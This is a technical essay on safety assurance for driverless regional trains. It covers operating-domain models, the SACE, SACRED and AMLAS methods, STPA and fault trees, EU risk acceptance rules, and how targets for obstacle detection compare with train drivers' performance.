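Osborne and Hawkins recommend starting an ODM with a few broad entries and adding detail only when a safety analysis shows that it matters. An analyst could instead list every conceivable object with its size, colour, texture and clothing, but most of that list will have no bearing on safety. In one of their examples, the analyst at first records only that moisture occurs. Once engineers have chosen the cameras and know how well the vehicle grips the ground, they may need separate entries for water on the surface, which lengthens the stopping distance, and water on the lens, which hides people.

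Too little detail in the ODM is also dangerous. *Guidance on the Safety Assurance of Autonomous Systems in Complex Environments (SACE)* (Hawkins, Alexander and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a robot whose ODM lists "walls" and "doors" but not their material, which matters because a lidar may not detect translucent ones. A train's lidar could likewise miss the glass side of a platform shelter.

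Nobody can prove that such a description is complete. *Assuring Safety of AI-based Systems*, by Zeller and Schnitzer (2025), who worked on safe.trAIn at Siemens, lists an inadequate ODD among the main safety concerns for the project's obstacle detection. The project argued that its ODD was sufficiently complete by pointing to the process that had produced it, with several kinds of evidence. It could not show that it had dealt with corner cases, the unusual situations in which a model becomes unreliable. That would have required a method for finding them within a defined ODD and evidence that the model performs well enough in them.

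### Micro-ODDs in a shunting yard

The ODD of a whole line is too broad to test, so a team can divide it into micro-ODDs. Schäfer and Cichon (2025), in *Incremental Validation of Automated Driving Functions using Generic Volumes*, did this for a shunting locomotive at the Munich North yard. They deliberately chose an easy task, in which the locomotive moves from a dead-end track to an arrival track on a clear day between 10 a.m. and 2 p.m., with little wind.

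The route is divided into four sections, each beginning where something new appears: a signal, a track branching off to the right, a track branching off to the left, and the last switch before the destination. Each section has its own pass criteria. In the second, for example, the locomotive must stop for an obstacle on its own track but drive past one on the neighbouring track.

Instead of listing possible obstacles, Schäfer and Cichon used cubes with edges of 0.5 to 3 metres. They argue that the locomotive only needs to know whether something is in the way, and that a list of animals and objects would never be complete. Eight variants of the four sections, each with six cube sizes and one run without a cube, made 56 simulated runs. The runs exposed several faults:

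- The software detected cubes with edges of up to almost 2 metres but missed larger ones, including one roughly as large as a freight wagon.
- It stopped for obstacles on the neighbouring track because its digital map had only 27 points for a 1.5-kilometre route and reproduced the curves too coarsely.
- With no obstacle ahead, it drove on past its destination, because nobody had programmed it to stop there.

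A single pass rate for the whole yard would have hidden where these faults occur. However, the locomotive detected obstacles with conventional lidar software, so the study does not test how well the approach works for a learned component. A cube also lacks much of what makes a person hard to detect, such as dark clothing or a crouching posture. And a real line needs many more micro-ODDs, whose boundaries the team has to justify even for conditions such as dusk, which does not begin at any particular brightness.

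### The eight stages of SACE

SACE, the guidance from the University of York that Hawkins and colleagues revised in July 2026, connects the description of the environment to the safety case. It supplements a company's normal safety process. At the end of each stage, the team fills in a prepared argument in Goal Structuring Notation with the documents it has just produced. For the driverless train, the stages could look like this:

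| Stage | What the team does |
|---|---|
| 1. Operating context | Defines what the train does by itself, writes the ODM and describes scenarios such as approaching a platform |
| 2. Hazardous scenarios | Works out which decisions in those scenarios could lead to harm |
| 3. Safe operating concept | Specifies how the train must behave to keep each hazardous scenario under control |
| 4. Safety requirements | Translates this behaviour into requirements for sensors, software and brakes |
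| 5. Design | Justifies the chosen design against the requirements |
| 6. Hazardous failures | Looks for dangers that the design itself introduces, such as false negatives |
| 7. Operation outside the context | Shows that the train recognises the limits of the ODM and stays safe beyond them |
| 8. Verification | Gathers evidence that the train and its subsystems meet the requirements |

The team repeats the stages because a design decision in stage 5 can create a hazard that belongs in stage 2. A companion guide, AMLAS, covers the learned component itself.

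In stage 2, Hawkins and colleagues compare the real situation with the system's internal picture of it and go through the possible decisions for each pairing. They demonstrate this with a robot that has an object in its path. The same analysis for a train approaching a platform could begin as follows:

| Person too close to the edge? | Person in the system's internal picture? | Decision | Outcome |
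|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Sound the horn and brake | Safe if enough distance remains |
| Yes | Yes | Keep the speed | Possible collision |
| Yes | No | Keep the speed | Possible collision |
| No | Yes | Brake hard | Standing passengers may fall |
| No | No | Keep the speed | Safe |

The cases in the second and third rows have the same outcome but need different remedies. In the second, the detector worked but the decision was wrong, while in the third the detector missed the person. Hawkins and colleagues therefore define a hazardous scenario only by what the train is doing, the state of its surroundings and the decision. They treat an incorrect internal picture of the surroundings as a possible cause.

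SACE does not define "sufficiently safe", so the team has to supply the definition as an input. Hawkins and colleagues illustrate how hard it is to find one with the example of the UK Law Commission, which asked the public how safe a self-driving car should be compared with a human driver. None of the three options won a majority.

### SACRED and a person at the platform edge

In *Safety Analysis of Autonomous Railway Systems*, Hunter, McDermid and Burton (2024) adapted SACE for trains and named the result SACRED (Safe Autonomy of Complex Railway Environments within a Digital Space). The intended application was a version of the Berlin S-Bahn that runs at GoA4 and detects obstacles with front-mounted cameras. This version of the S-Bahn exists only as a concept, so there is little to test. SACRED is meant to establish whether such a concept is feasible before anyone invests heavily in it,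 and which of its properties engineers should measure.

Its main addition to SACE is a distinction between physical and digital hazards. A physical hazard concerns effects in the real world, such as somebody standing at the platform edge. A digital hazard concerns the way a computer represents that world, such as a detector placing that person half a metre further back than they are. Hunter and colleagues intend each kind to have its own metrics and expected responses, but leave the details to future work.

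The distinction is awkward in a safety case. A wrong position in a computer can harm someone only once the train acts on it, so SACE lists it as a cause. If a team enters both hazards in the same log, it may count one accident twice. Still, it is useful to ask, for every object on the line, what could happen to it and how the computer could misrepresent it.

Hunter and colleagues describe the seven steps but don't apply them to a specific hazard. The details of the following example are invented. A regional train passes through a small station at 80 km/h at dusk, while somebody in a dark coat stands 30 centimetres from the platform edge.

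1. Concept assurance: The team turns the general idea into an ODM and selects a critical scenario. The ODM lists low platforms without doors, waiting passengers, weak lighting and dusk. The scenario is the one just described.
2. Hazard identification: The team lists hazards from the ODM and from experience with earlier systems, labels each as physical or digital and gives it a provisional rank. The physical hazard is that the train passes with somebody within its reach. For the digital hazards, Hunter and colleagues refer to established methods based on guide words. These prompt the team to ask whether a detection could be missing, unfounded, late or wrong. A late detection, for example, might leave no room to brake.
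3. Requirements capture and assurance: The team checks its list against incident reports and interviews with drivers, and finds out how drivers respond today. The drivers might explain that they sound the horn before this station, and that passengers lean over the edge to see whether their train is coming.
4. Hazard classification: The team ranks the hazards again with this new knowledge. Leaning over the edge was missing from the ODM, so the team adds it and repeats steps 2 and 3. It ranks this hazard near the top, because somebody can lean out in less than a second, when it is too late to brake.
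5. Failure management: The team plans for the case that detection fails. A train cannot react to a person whom it has not detected, so this protection must work without detection. The train could slow down and sound its horn before every such platform at dusk, whether or not it detects anybody. The team also arranges to record and analyse missed detections, for instance by comparing the train's data with platform cameras.
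6. Design assurance: The team compares the concept with available technology. At a deceleration of 1 metre per second squared, the train needs about 247 metres to stop from 80 km/h. If the best available detector finds a person in dark clothes at dusk only within 100 metres, the train can travel at no more than about 50 km/h, and somewhat less once the team allows for reaction time.
7. Safe operating concept: The team combines the rankings, responses and design limits in a document that states where and how the train may run. It might say that at dusk the train sounds its horn and passes platforms without doors at no more than 45 km/h.

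The end product is the safe operating concept, which the team revises as it learns more. In SACE, it can also contain reduced operating domains, which are tighter limits for conditions such as a fault. Hawkins and colleagues give the example of a passenger shuttle that loses its long-range sensors and continues slowly to a safe place. If the train's lidar failed at dusk, a similar rule might allow it to run slowly to the next station and end the journey there.

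### Interviews with eight rail professionals

Step 3 depends on people who know the railway. Hunter and colleagues (2025) interviewed eight of them, found through ASLEF, the British train drivers' union. Three were drivers, two had designed routes, and three worked in driver training or union safety. They discussed automation, accidents and the railway as a whole, and the interviewers ended by asking each person to define railway safety in a phrase.

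The drivers tended to see safety as something the railway provides if they do their job properly. They summed it up as "the ability to get from A to B without hitting anyone". The route designers took it to mean that everyone follows the rules, which the industry adjusts after each accident investigation. The other three disagreed with one another. One pointed out that closing a line is also risky, because some passengers will then travel by car. This is a good argument against making a safe operating concept as cautious as possible, since a safety case for the train would not include the additional road deaths.

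Most of these answers base safety on past operation. A line counts as safe after it has run for years with few casualties, and designers of new lines follow guidelines from older ones, but a driverless train has no such record. The interviews do support describing each line individually. Participants said that drivers must know the signals, level crossings and station entry speeds kilometres in advance, and Hunter and colleagues report that learning a first route typically takes 13 to 18 months.

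The participants named two metrics, signals passed at danger (SPADs) and crashworthiness. A SPAD occurs when a train passes a stop signal or goes beyond the section for which it has permission. Hunter and colleagues derive two measures from this, the SPAD rate and the time a driver takes to detect a signal. They quote a rate of 1 in 43,000 for British passenger drivers, but do not say whether this is per signal, per journey or something else. Crashworthiness is how well a train protects its passengers in an accident, and they set it aside as unrelated to automation.

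Neither metric covers people on the platform, because a train can obey every signal and still hit someone. The SPAD rate is still a good model for a safety metric because it counts a clearly defined dangerous event. The study is a limited source of hazards. Its eight participants cannot represent the industry, since they came from one country and were recruited through a union whose members' jobs are at stake. The study also does not compile their experience into a list of hazards for any particular line.

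### Predicting what a driver does next

*Milestone Determination for Autonomous Railway Operation*, a second follow-up study from York (H, McD et al., 2025; surnames abbreviated in the original), tries to turn an ODM into something a computer can use. It describes a journey as a sequence of states, such as cruising or braking, with milestones marking the transitions. For example, a driver who sees a platform edge knows to stop cruising and prepare to halt.

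They ran 25 simulated journeys from Swalwell Junction to Newcastle in OpenBVE, a train simulator, and collected more than 2 million data points on speed, braking, acceleration and signals. A statistical model then had to predict the next input to the power and brake controls. The standard method, Gaussian naive Bayes, takes the general probability of each input and multiplies it by the probability of every current observation given that input. It chooses the input with the highest product. H and colleagues raised each observation's probability to a power, or weight, that depends on the state:

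P(input) × P(observation 1 | input)^weight 1 × P(observation 2 | input)^weight 2 × …

Suppose the current speed is four times as likely before braking as before applying power. With a weight of 1, the speed favours braking by a factor of 4. With a weight of 1.5, which H and colleagues use for speed while cruising, the factor rises to 8. They give acceleration a weight of 0.1 in the same state, so a fourfold difference there would favour braking by a factor of only 1.15. A railway professional who knew the route helped set the weights, and the team then tuned them for the best results.

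| State | Naive Bayes | With weights | With weights and previous inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cruising | 65–75% | about 80% | about 90% |
| Acknowledging a signal warning | about 99% | about 99% | about 99% |
| Engine check | about 65% | about 60% | about 85% |
| Reducing speed | about 85% | 95–99% | about 82–99% |
| Increasing speed | about 85% | 95–99% | about 82–99% |

Knowing the state clearly helps in most rows. The size of the gain is less certain, because H and colleagues tuned the weights for this one route and report no test on separate journeys. Outside the simulator, they also struggled to store and use previous inputs, which had produced the best figures for cruising and the engine check.

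In a small experiment in the same paper, H and colleagues trained an image detector on OSDaR23, a public set of railway recordings, and tested it on real pictures of green signals on a British main line, taken from 400 metres away. It did not detect the signals. They chose this distance because a driver should be able to see a signal for 4 to 8 seconds before passing it, which is roughly 220 to 440 metres at 125 mph.

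This failure shows that a team cannot assume that a public data set covers its own line. It does not show that cameras are unable to read signals at 400 metres, because the training recordings were made mainly for obstacles and tracks, many had a low resolution, and a distant signal covers only a handful of pixels. For obstacles, 400 metres would not be enough at 125 mph, since a train braking at 1 metre per second squared needs about 1,560 metres to stop. Drivers manage with a shorter view of a stop signal because earlier signals warn them, but nothing gives advance warning of a person on the track.

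### Does SACRED produce safety metrics?

Hunter and colleagues introduced SACRED in 2024 as a way of "determining important safety metrics for autonomous systems". The method helps a team decide what to measure. In the platform example, following the steps leads the team to measure the share of people close to the edge at dusk whom the system has not reported by the time the train is 100 metres away. A team that began with the detector's average accuracy might never have looked at dusk separately.

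However, the 2024 paper gives no threshold for this or any other quantity, and its conclusion refers to "qualitative metrics". In the worked example, the speed limit comes from the braking formula and an assumed detection range. None of the seven steps sets a maximum rate at which the detector may miss people.

The milestone study's figures measure how well a model predicts the inputs to the controls. If 100 of the 10,000 predictions in a run are wrong, the accuracy is 99%, whether the errors are brief delays scattered over the journey or all fall in the few seconds when the train should have braked. A prediction that reproduced a driver's mistake would also count as correct. H and colleagues note that in the cruising state the models typically failed by going too fast, and a safety metric would have to count those errors separately from harmless ones. None of the study's variables describes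 a person or an obstacle.

The requirement that a signal be visible for 4 to 8 seconds comes closest to a safety metric with a threshold. It was already in British drivers' handbooks, so SACRED's contribution was to identify it as relevant.

### System-theoretic process analysis

SACRED is not the only way to find hazards on a railway. System-theoretic process analysis (STPA) treats safety as a problem of control. The analyst begins with the losses to prevent, then draws a diagram of who or what controls the train, with all commands and feedback. After that, the analyst asks how each command could be unsafe, and finally why this might happen. For the brake command at the platform, the third step could produce four answers:

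- The train does not brake although somebody is at the edge.
- It brakes hard although nobody is there, and passengers fall.
- It brakes too late.
- It brakes but releases the brake too soon, because the person has disappeared behind a pillar for a moment.

The last answer leads to a requirement to keep braking for some time after the last detection. An analyst who asked only which components could break might have missed this requirement, because the camera, computer and brake all work. In *Towards applying STPA to autonomous railway systems*, Tonk, Boussif and El-Koursi (2025) criticize traditional methods for concentrating on component failures and simple combinations of them.

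An STPA can be no better than its diagram. Tonk and colleagues have drawn one for European trains at GoA2, which have a driver in the cab. They plan to extend it to driverless trains at GoA3 and GoA4, and they have not yet searched for unsafe commands.

The European research programme Europe's Rail has already analysed hazards at GoA3 and GoA4, but it worked upwards from individual functions. Its *Safety analysis for ATO functions* (2025) examines what happens when functions of the automatic driving system fail, and which independent safeguards, such as automatic protection against excessive speed, would limit the harm. The analysts could not confirm the designers' assumption that the module that drives the train needs only Basic Integrity. They left perception to another team and acknowledged that a top-down analysis is also needed, since some hazards do not arise from the failure of any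 listed function.

Their experience also shows that a good list of hazards doesn't ensure that the design will address them. An earlier project had identified hazards in a previous version of the design and given the designers the list, but had little further contact with them. Europe's Rail found that some of the safety gaps remained in the next version.

### Component fault and deficiency trees

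Once a team knows a hazard, it can work backwards to the causes with a fault tree. The hazard is at the top, and the branches below it show which failures could produce it, alone or together. Zeller's *Safety Assurance of Autonomous Systems using Machine Learning* presents a version for systems with learned components, and safe.trAIn planned to use this version for its obstacle detection. Each component has its own small tree, so different experts can work on the camera, the lidar and the software that combines them. The trees include deficiencies as well as faults. A deficiency is a weakness together with the condition that triggers it, such as a network trained on few images of dark coats and a person in a dark coat at dusk.

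For the platform, the top event could be that the train fails to slow down for a person at the edge. If either the camera or the lidar is enough to detect the person, both have to miss them. The camera might miss them because of the dark coat, and the lidar because they are standing so close to a pillar that the two look like one object. These two deficiencies form a minimal cut set, a combination that is sufficient to cause the hazard but would not be if any element were removed. A fault in the software that combines the sensor data forms a cut set by itself, so that software needs additional protection.

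Zeller tried the method on a small rover that avoids collisions with ultrasonic sensors and a camera, and found it feasible. The method complements STPA well, because STPA can supply the top events and the tree then traces their causes through the design. But a tree with a separate deficiency for each sensor can be misleading, because if fog blinds the camera and the lidar at once, that single cause looks like two independent ones. Zeller suggests that in some cases it is better to represent weaknesses and triggering conditions as separate elements, which would show that the fog is a shared cause.

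For ordinary component faults, engineers can use failure rates to calculate how often the top event will occur. Zeller knew of no method that did this for deficiencies. The rate would depend on how often people in dark coats stand at the edge at dusk and how often the network then misses them, and both figures are uncertain. Zeller proposes Bayesian networks, which can represent such dependencies and uncertainties, as a possible next step.

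## Setting the safety target for obstacle detection

Once the hazard log contains "the train fails to detect a person on the track", the company has to decide how often this may happen. Researchers have proposed several targets for driverless trains on open track. Some limit failures per operating hour and others limit failures per obstacle, so comparing the two kinds requires knowing how often a train meets an obstacle.

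### The three principles for accepting a risk

Regulation 402/2013 (European Union, 2013) lets the company choose between a code of practice, a comparable system and an explicit risk estimate. The assessment body is not allowed to impose any of them, and the company can choose differently for different hazards.

If a code of practice covers a hazard, the company follows the code, records it in the hazard log as a safety requirement and need not analyse the risk further. Thomas and Conrad found no generally accepted code for safety-critical machine learning in any industry. However, a code that does not mention machine learning can still specify how well a function must work. Such a code sets the safety target but does not help to show that a trained model meets it.

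A comparable system, or reference system, must have proved acceptably safe in use and must still qualify for approval today. Its functions, interfaces, operating conditions and surroundings must also be similar to those of the new system. The company can derive its safety requirements from the reference system's accident records or safety analyses. Driverless metros don't qualify as a reference for open track, because their builders kept people off the line. The obvious alternative is today's train with a driver.

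In an explicit risk estimate, the company works out how often a hazard would cause harm and how severe the harm would be, then compares the result with criteria in European or national law. The safety target is the same for a trained model as for a relay circuit that does the same job.

### Codes of practice for platforms and trespassers

The federal German Centre for Rail Traffic Research (DZSF) commissioned the ATO-RISK project to derive such criteria for GoA3 and GoA4. Braband, Kinas and colleagues describe the project in *Tagungsband Scientific Railway Signalling Symposium 2023*, edited by Oetting and Milius (2023). They found usable codes for several functions. For example, a European fire protection standard has a category for automated trains without staff trained for emergencies and lists where such trains need fire detectors.

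For platforms, Braband and colleagues turned to VDV 399, the German guidance behind the driverless Nuremberg metro. Its test object is a ball 30 centimetres across, weighing 10 kilograms where weight matters, and its hazards lead to SIL 1. They would apply it to a regional train entering a station, because such a train is slow and brakes much like a metro train. A train that passes the platform at speed needs an explicit risk estimate.

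The project sorted people on the open track by their reason for being there. German law forbids trespassers and people attempting suicide from entering the track, and the project treats this law as the code of practice that covers them. The company therefore needs no numerical target for trespassers, though the train should still detect them as well as it can. Children, people with disabilities and anyone who has slipped down an embankment require an explicit risk estimate.

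Leaving trespassers out of the safety target probably changes the design very little, because a detector that finds children will usually find adults too, but it can make the target much looser. If nine out of ten people on the track are trespassers and the target excludes them, the train can miss ten times as large a share of people and still meet the same hourly limit. *Analysis of the Safety Level of Obstacle Detection in Autonomous Railway Vehicles* (Rosić, Stamenković and colleagues, 2022) reports that level crossing accidents and unauthorised people on the track account for the vast majority of obstacle-related casualties in Europe. A safety case that excluded trespassers would be legally consistent but hard to defend after an accident.

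### Targets per operating hour

For explicit estimates, the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2015/1136* (2015) set two design targets for electronic systems:

- At most 10⁻⁹ failures per operating hour, if a failure can lead directly to an accident that typically affects many people and kills several.
- At most 10⁻⁷ per operating hour, if it can lead directly to an accident that typically affects very few people and kills at least one.

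"Directly" means nothing else has to fail. For the regional train, a missed person seems to fall under the second target. A missed lorry or fallen tree could fall under the first, because the train might derail. The company may use a weaker target if the failure does not lead directly to the accident and barriers outside the system, such as a fence, make up the difference. It may also use one if it can show that the country's existing level of safety will not drop.

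*Probabilistic Risk Assessment of an Obstacle Detection System* (Gleirscher, Haxthausen and Peleska, 2023) adopts a THR of 10⁻⁷ per hour for false negatives, the upper limit of SIL 3. The paper takes this figure from Rangra and colleagues and justifies it on the grounds that a freight train hitting an obstacle endangers fewer people than a passenger train would. It also cites ATO-RISK, which considers SIL 3 the strictest level necessary and describes conditions under which a lower one might be enough. The freight argument does not apply to a regional train that hits a lorry. Whether the train carries freight or passengers matters less when the victim is a person on the track, so 10⁻⁷ remains plausible for that hazard.

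ATO-RISK's results vary with the function. According to Thomas and Conrad, Braband and colleagues arrived at levels from SIL 1 to, in exceptional cases, SIL 3, which corresponds to hourly rates from 10⁻⁵ down to 10⁻⁸. The analysts used a matrix-based German pre-standard. For each way a function could fail, they chose an accident class by comparing the likely outcome with typical events, took barriers into account and read the requirement from the matrix. The accident classes assume a severe but credible outcome, not an average one. A fully quantitative analysis was not possible because Germany lacks the data to estimate all its parameters reliably.

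A learned component must meet the hourly rate, but the European Commission also requires the company to control systematic failures, using processes that come from commonly acknowledged standards and are as strict as the target demands. It defines a systematic failure as one that recurs under a particular combination of inputs or conditions, which would include a detector regularly missing people in dark coats at dusk. EN 50716 contains no such process for trained models, and an explicit estimate does not fill that gap, although it can provide a target.

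### Targets per obstacle

The safe.trAIn project set a limit of 1% on the probability of failure on demand. In an April 2025 keynote on the project, Marc Zeller of Siemens explained that regional trains rarely encounter obstacles, so it makes more sense to ask how often the system fails when there is one. Zeller equated this probability with 1 minus recall, where recall is the share of obstacles that the system detects. If a system detects 990 out of 1,000 obstacles, its recall is 99% and its probability of failure on demand is 1%.

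Converting this into an hourly rate takes one multiplication:

misses per hour = obstacles per hour × probability of missing each one

Suppose, purely for illustration, that a train meets a dangerous obstacle once in 10,000 hours. A 1% miss rate then gives one miss per million hours. To get down to one per ten million, the system may miss only 0.1% of obstacles. The result shifts in proportion to the assumed frequency:

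| Assumed frequency of dangerous obstacles | Misses per hour if the system misses 1% | Miss rate needed for 10⁻⁷ per hour |
|---|---|---|
| One in 1,000 hours | 10⁻⁵ | 0.01% |
| One in 10,000 hours | 10⁻⁶ | 0.1% |
| One in 100,000 hours | 10⁻⁷ | 1% |

The two targets agree only in the last row, which corresponds to two dangerous obstacles a year across a fleet of 50 trains that each run 4,000 hours a year. That seems very few for a line with level crossings.

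EN 50129 assigns safety integrity levels (SILs) by hourly rates alone, so a 1% probability of failure on demand must be multiplied by an obstacle frequency before it can be given a SIL. IEC 61508, the general standard for functional safety, has a separate table for functions needed no more than once a year, in which 1% is the boundary between SIL 1 and SIL 2. For a train that runs 4,000 hours a year, that table would apply if the train met an obstacle every 10,000 hours (0.4 a year), but not if it met one every 2,500 hours (1.6 a year).

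### How often trains meet obstacles

Accident statistics are a poor guide to this frequency, because most encounters end without a collision and most countries do not count such encounters. Rosić and colleagues found the best records in Denmark. For 2019, the Danish safety authority reported 13 serious and 186 minor accidents involving obstacles, and more than 1,200 near misses with people or at level crossings. Converting these counts to an hourly rate would require the number of hours that Danish trains ran.

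Rosić and colleagues also surveyed 68 Serbian train drivers with an average of 21.7 years of experience. The drivers recalled 53 collisions and 255 near misses with people during their careers, as well as 69 collisions and 217 near misses at level crossings. That makes 594 events in about 1,476 years of work. Assuming each driver spends 1,000 hours a year driving, this is roughly one event every 2,500 hours. At that frequency, a 1% miss rate would give 4 misses per million hours, and a THR of 10⁻⁷ per hour would require a miss rate of 0.025%.

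This estimate could easily be several times too high or too low. For most types of event, the drivers gave approximate frequencies from memory, and Serbian level crossings may be more dangerous than those on the line in question. The estimate also depends on what counts as an obstacle. In many near misses, the person steps off the track in time, perhaps on hearing the horn. If these encounters count towards the frequency, the test set used to calculate the miss rate must include them too. If the team took the frequency from serious accidents but the miss rate from easy encounters, the result would be reassuring but meaningless.

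### What drivers achieve

Tagiew and Balaji (2025), in *Measuring Train Driver Performance as Key to Approval of Driverless Trains*, argue that the human driver can legally serve as the reference system. The regulation requires similar functions and interfaces, not identical ones, and they report a consensus that a colour camera is similar to the human eye. A lidar can make the legal comparison harder, even though it helps detect obstacles in the dark, because it is not similar to the eye. A company that uses one has to show by one of the other routes that the train is at least as safe as with a driver.

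The comparison also requires an error rate for the driver. Thomas and Conrad mention an assumed rate of 10⁻³ per hour, which they call simplistic. An hourly rate is also an odd unit here, because a driver would make ten errors in 10,000 hours. If an obstacle appeared once in that time, most of the errors would have to occur with nothing on the track.

In ATO-RISK, a figure of the same size applies to each action. Braband and colleagues estimated how often a driver fails to deal properly with an obstacle clearly recognisable as one. A German method from 1993 gave 2 in 1,000. That method is designed to overestimate human error, which is cautious when a driver serves as a safeguard but too lenient when a machine has to match the driver. The project therefore halved the figure to 1 in 1,000. A British method for railway tasks gave 2.94 to 8.64 in 1,000. For objects not immediately recognisable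 as obstacles, it gave error probabilities of up to 1, which means certain failure.

Accident data suggest that drivers perform much worse. Lahneche and colleagues, whose results Tagiew and Balaji summarise, analysed accidents in an undisclosed European region from January 2022 to January 2024. Records don't show how many obstacles drivers avoided, so they estimated how often obstacles occur from accidents at night and in curves, where drivers cannot see an obstacle in time. They then used the lower number of collisions in good visibility to estimate how many drivers had prevented. By this method, drivers prevented an estimated 28.43% of potential collisions in good visibility, with a 95% confidence interval from 15.70% to 39.80%, and 11.81% over all conditions. These estimates depend heavily on how well the accidents in poor visibility represent the number of obstacles at other times.

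With the illustrative frequency of one obstacle in 10,000 hours, the figures compare as follows:

| Yardstick | Failures per obstacle | Failures per hour |
|---|---|---|
| Driver, clearly recognisable obstacle, German method | 0.1% | 10⁻⁷ |
| Driver, same task, British method | 0.29–0.86% | 2.9 × 10⁻⁷ to 8.6 × 10⁻⁷ |
| safe.trAIn target | 1% | 10⁻⁶ |
| Driver, collisions not avoided in good visibility | about 72% | 7.2 × 10⁻⁵ |
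| Driver, collisions not avoided in all conditions | about 88% | 8.8 × 10⁻⁵ |

The last two rows count collisions, while the others count errors. A driver can hit somebody without making an error, for example when the person steps onto the track 100 metres ahead. In German field experiments cited by Tagiew and Balaji, drivers typically detected a person by day at 240 metres, or at 400 metres if the person wore a safety jacket. At night they detected people at less than 60 metres, with or without a jacket. At a deceleration of 1 metre per second squared, a train can stop within 240 metres from about 79 km/h and within 60 metres from about 39 km/h, before allowing for reaction time. At normal line speeds, braking distance explains many of the collisions.

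Even a perfect detector cannot prevent a collision with an obstacle that appears within the train's braking distance. A miss rate of 1% therefore means little unless the target also specifies the minimum distance at which the train must detect an obstacle. A system that detects 99% of people, but only at 60 metres, would meet the 1% target, but a train travelling at 100 km/h would rarely stop in time.

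DZSF has tried to measure directly how well drivers detect obstacles. In its ATO-Sense project, 43 qualified drivers in two simulators sounded the horn whenever they saw an orange or brown cube beside or on the track. The cubes had edges of 90 or 180 centimetres and appeared about 800 metres ahead. The published data set gives times and distances for 711 reactions at speeds between 40 and 160 km/h. Neither the project report nor the cleaned data gives the number of cubes the drivers missed, so nobody can calculate a probability of failure on demand from them. The drivers also knew what to look for and met a cube every few minutes, whereas a real driver may go months without meeting an obstacle.

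### Arguments for and against a target based on drivers

Rosić and colleagues consider driver-level safety the basic requirement. European rail law aims to preserve the existing level of safety, which has been improving, and Rosić and colleagues see no strong reason to demand more of a new detection system. A stricter target could also keep a line closed and move its passengers onto the road. A target based on drivers is also practical for developers, who, as Tagiew and Balaji point out, need a clear target before they can decide how much data to collect and estimate the cost.

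The same rule about preserving safety can also be a reason not to use drivers' average performance as the target. The Serbian drivers usually do no more than sound the horn for a railway worker on the track, who is trained to step aside, but they start braking from far away for a small child. They also judge a person's body language. A detector with the same average performance could do worse than drivers with children and better with workers, and the average would not show this. Different drivers also make different mistakes, while all the trains in a fleet that use the same frozen model will tend to fail in the same situation. A target for the whole line therefore needs separate limits for the groups and conditions where a failure would be worst.

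Public acceptance is another difficulty. safe.trAIn has separate objectives for protecting passengers from heavy obstacles and for protecting people on the track, and Zeller's keynote describes the second as probably necessary for the public to accept driverless trains. Few passengers know how rarely a driver can stop in time, but after a fatal accident investigators could replay the camera images and see the victim in every one. Rosić and colleagues note that responsibility moves from the driver to those who designed and approved the system. Matching a driver who avoids 28% of collisions would therefore do little to reassure a manufacturer.

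The accident data seem more useful as a minimum than as the target. Where the train has room to stop, the target should be much stricter, because an attentive driver seldom fails there. By ATO-RISK's estimates, a 1% failure rate is slightly worse than a driver's when the obstacle is clearly recognisable and far better when it is hard to recognise. Whether it is "overall as good as driver", as safe.trAIn intended, depends on how common each kind of obstacle is on the line.

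The sources disagree on which principle supports the 1%. Zeller presented it as a comparison with a reference system, based on ATO-RISK and further analysis, while Thomas and Conrad list it under explicit risk estimation. For the comparison, an assessor would expect measured driver performance under similar conditions. For the explicit estimate, the assessor would expect an obstacle frequency and a rate to compare the estimate with.

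### DIN SPEC 91516

A German document, DIN SPEC 91516, is meant to describe human performance in driving trains so that developers can specify AI systems against it. In 2025, Thomas and Conrad wrote that a temporary standards group was working on it. That same year, Tagiew and Balaji already discussed developing it into a full standard and hoped the simulator data would help set the targets.

A DIN SPEC does not need the broad consensus of a full standard, so a company may have to justify using it as a code of practice. It could still spare each project from defending its own figure for driver performance, provided it specifies how often drivers miss obstacles and how quickly they react.

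## Writing the safety argument for the learned component

A target such as "miss at most 1% of obstacles" applies to the whole detection system. The safety case also needs an argument that the trained model performs well enough for the system to meet that target, and EN 50716 offers no approved combination of techniques for this. Researchers have developed two main ways to structure the argument. A team can show that it carried out each stage of development properly, or that it has dealt with each known weakness of machine learning.

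### The six stages of AMLAS

AMLAS (Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems) is the companion guide to SACE and follows the stages of development. As in SACE, the team completes a prepared argument, called an argument pattern, for each stage, using that stage's documents, data and test results.

Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems*, set out the claims and the evidence for them. For the regional train's person detector, they could look like this:

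| Stage | Claim | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Scope | The detector meets the safety requirements that the train's design assigns to it, on this line | Descriptions of the line, the train and the detector |
| 2. Requirements | The requirements for the model preserve the intent of those for the detector | Expert reviews or simulations |
| 3. Data | The recordings are relevant, complete, accurate and balanced | Data requirements, checks of the recordings, a log of how the team produced them |
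| 4. Training | The type of model, its parameters and the way the team developed it suit the requirements | Development log, the developers' own test results |
| 5. Verification | The model meets each requirement on data that played no part in its development | Independent test results and, where possible, mathematical proofs |
| 6. Deployment | The detector still meets its requirements on the train's own computer and cameras | Integration tests, a log of assumptions, plans for monitoring |

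Paterson and colleagues work through the stages for a car that has to recognise stop signs. The team first decides how many signs the car may miss per 1,000 miles, perhaps by comparison with a competent human driver. It then uses the number of signs in that distance to work out the acceptable chance of missing any one sign. The camera takes many pictures of each sign, so the team also has to set the share of pictures in which the detector must find the sign. In the example, this is 95% of those taken within 80 metres of the sign.

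A detector can meet the 95% requirement even if the car drives through one stop sign in twenty. This happens if the detector misses one sign in twenty in every picture of it and finds the other nineteen in every picture. Stage 2 gives the team a chance to notice that a requirement is too weak in this way, because the team has to justify how it translates each requirement on the vehicle into a requirement on the model. In the example, the model must reach a single score of at least 0.90, which combines missed, false and misplaced detections. Paterson and colleagues point out that the team must still show that a model with this score satisfies each of the original requirements.

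The model must also reach the score in bad conditions. The example distinguishes four levels each of rain, fog and glare, and three levels each of ambient light, obstructed view and damage to the sign. That makes 1,728 combinations, and the data requirements include recordings of every viable one. In practice, the recordings will have gaps. In the example, they come from Germany although the car will drive in Britain, so the developers have to remove signs that British roads don't use. There are also too few pictures of heavy rain, so they add artificial ones.

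For stage 5, the team withholds a separate set of verification data from the developers. This set should contain more than its share of difficult cases, such as partly hidden signs in fog and poor light, and does not need to be balanced. The testers can also add increasing amounts of artificial fog to the pictures until the model falls below its required score, then compare that fog level with the densest fog they expect on the road.

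A model that passes its verification tests can still perform worse once installed. A small onboard computer, for example, may store the parameters with less precision than the training computer. In stage 6, the team therefore repeats the tests on the hardware that the vehicle will carry.

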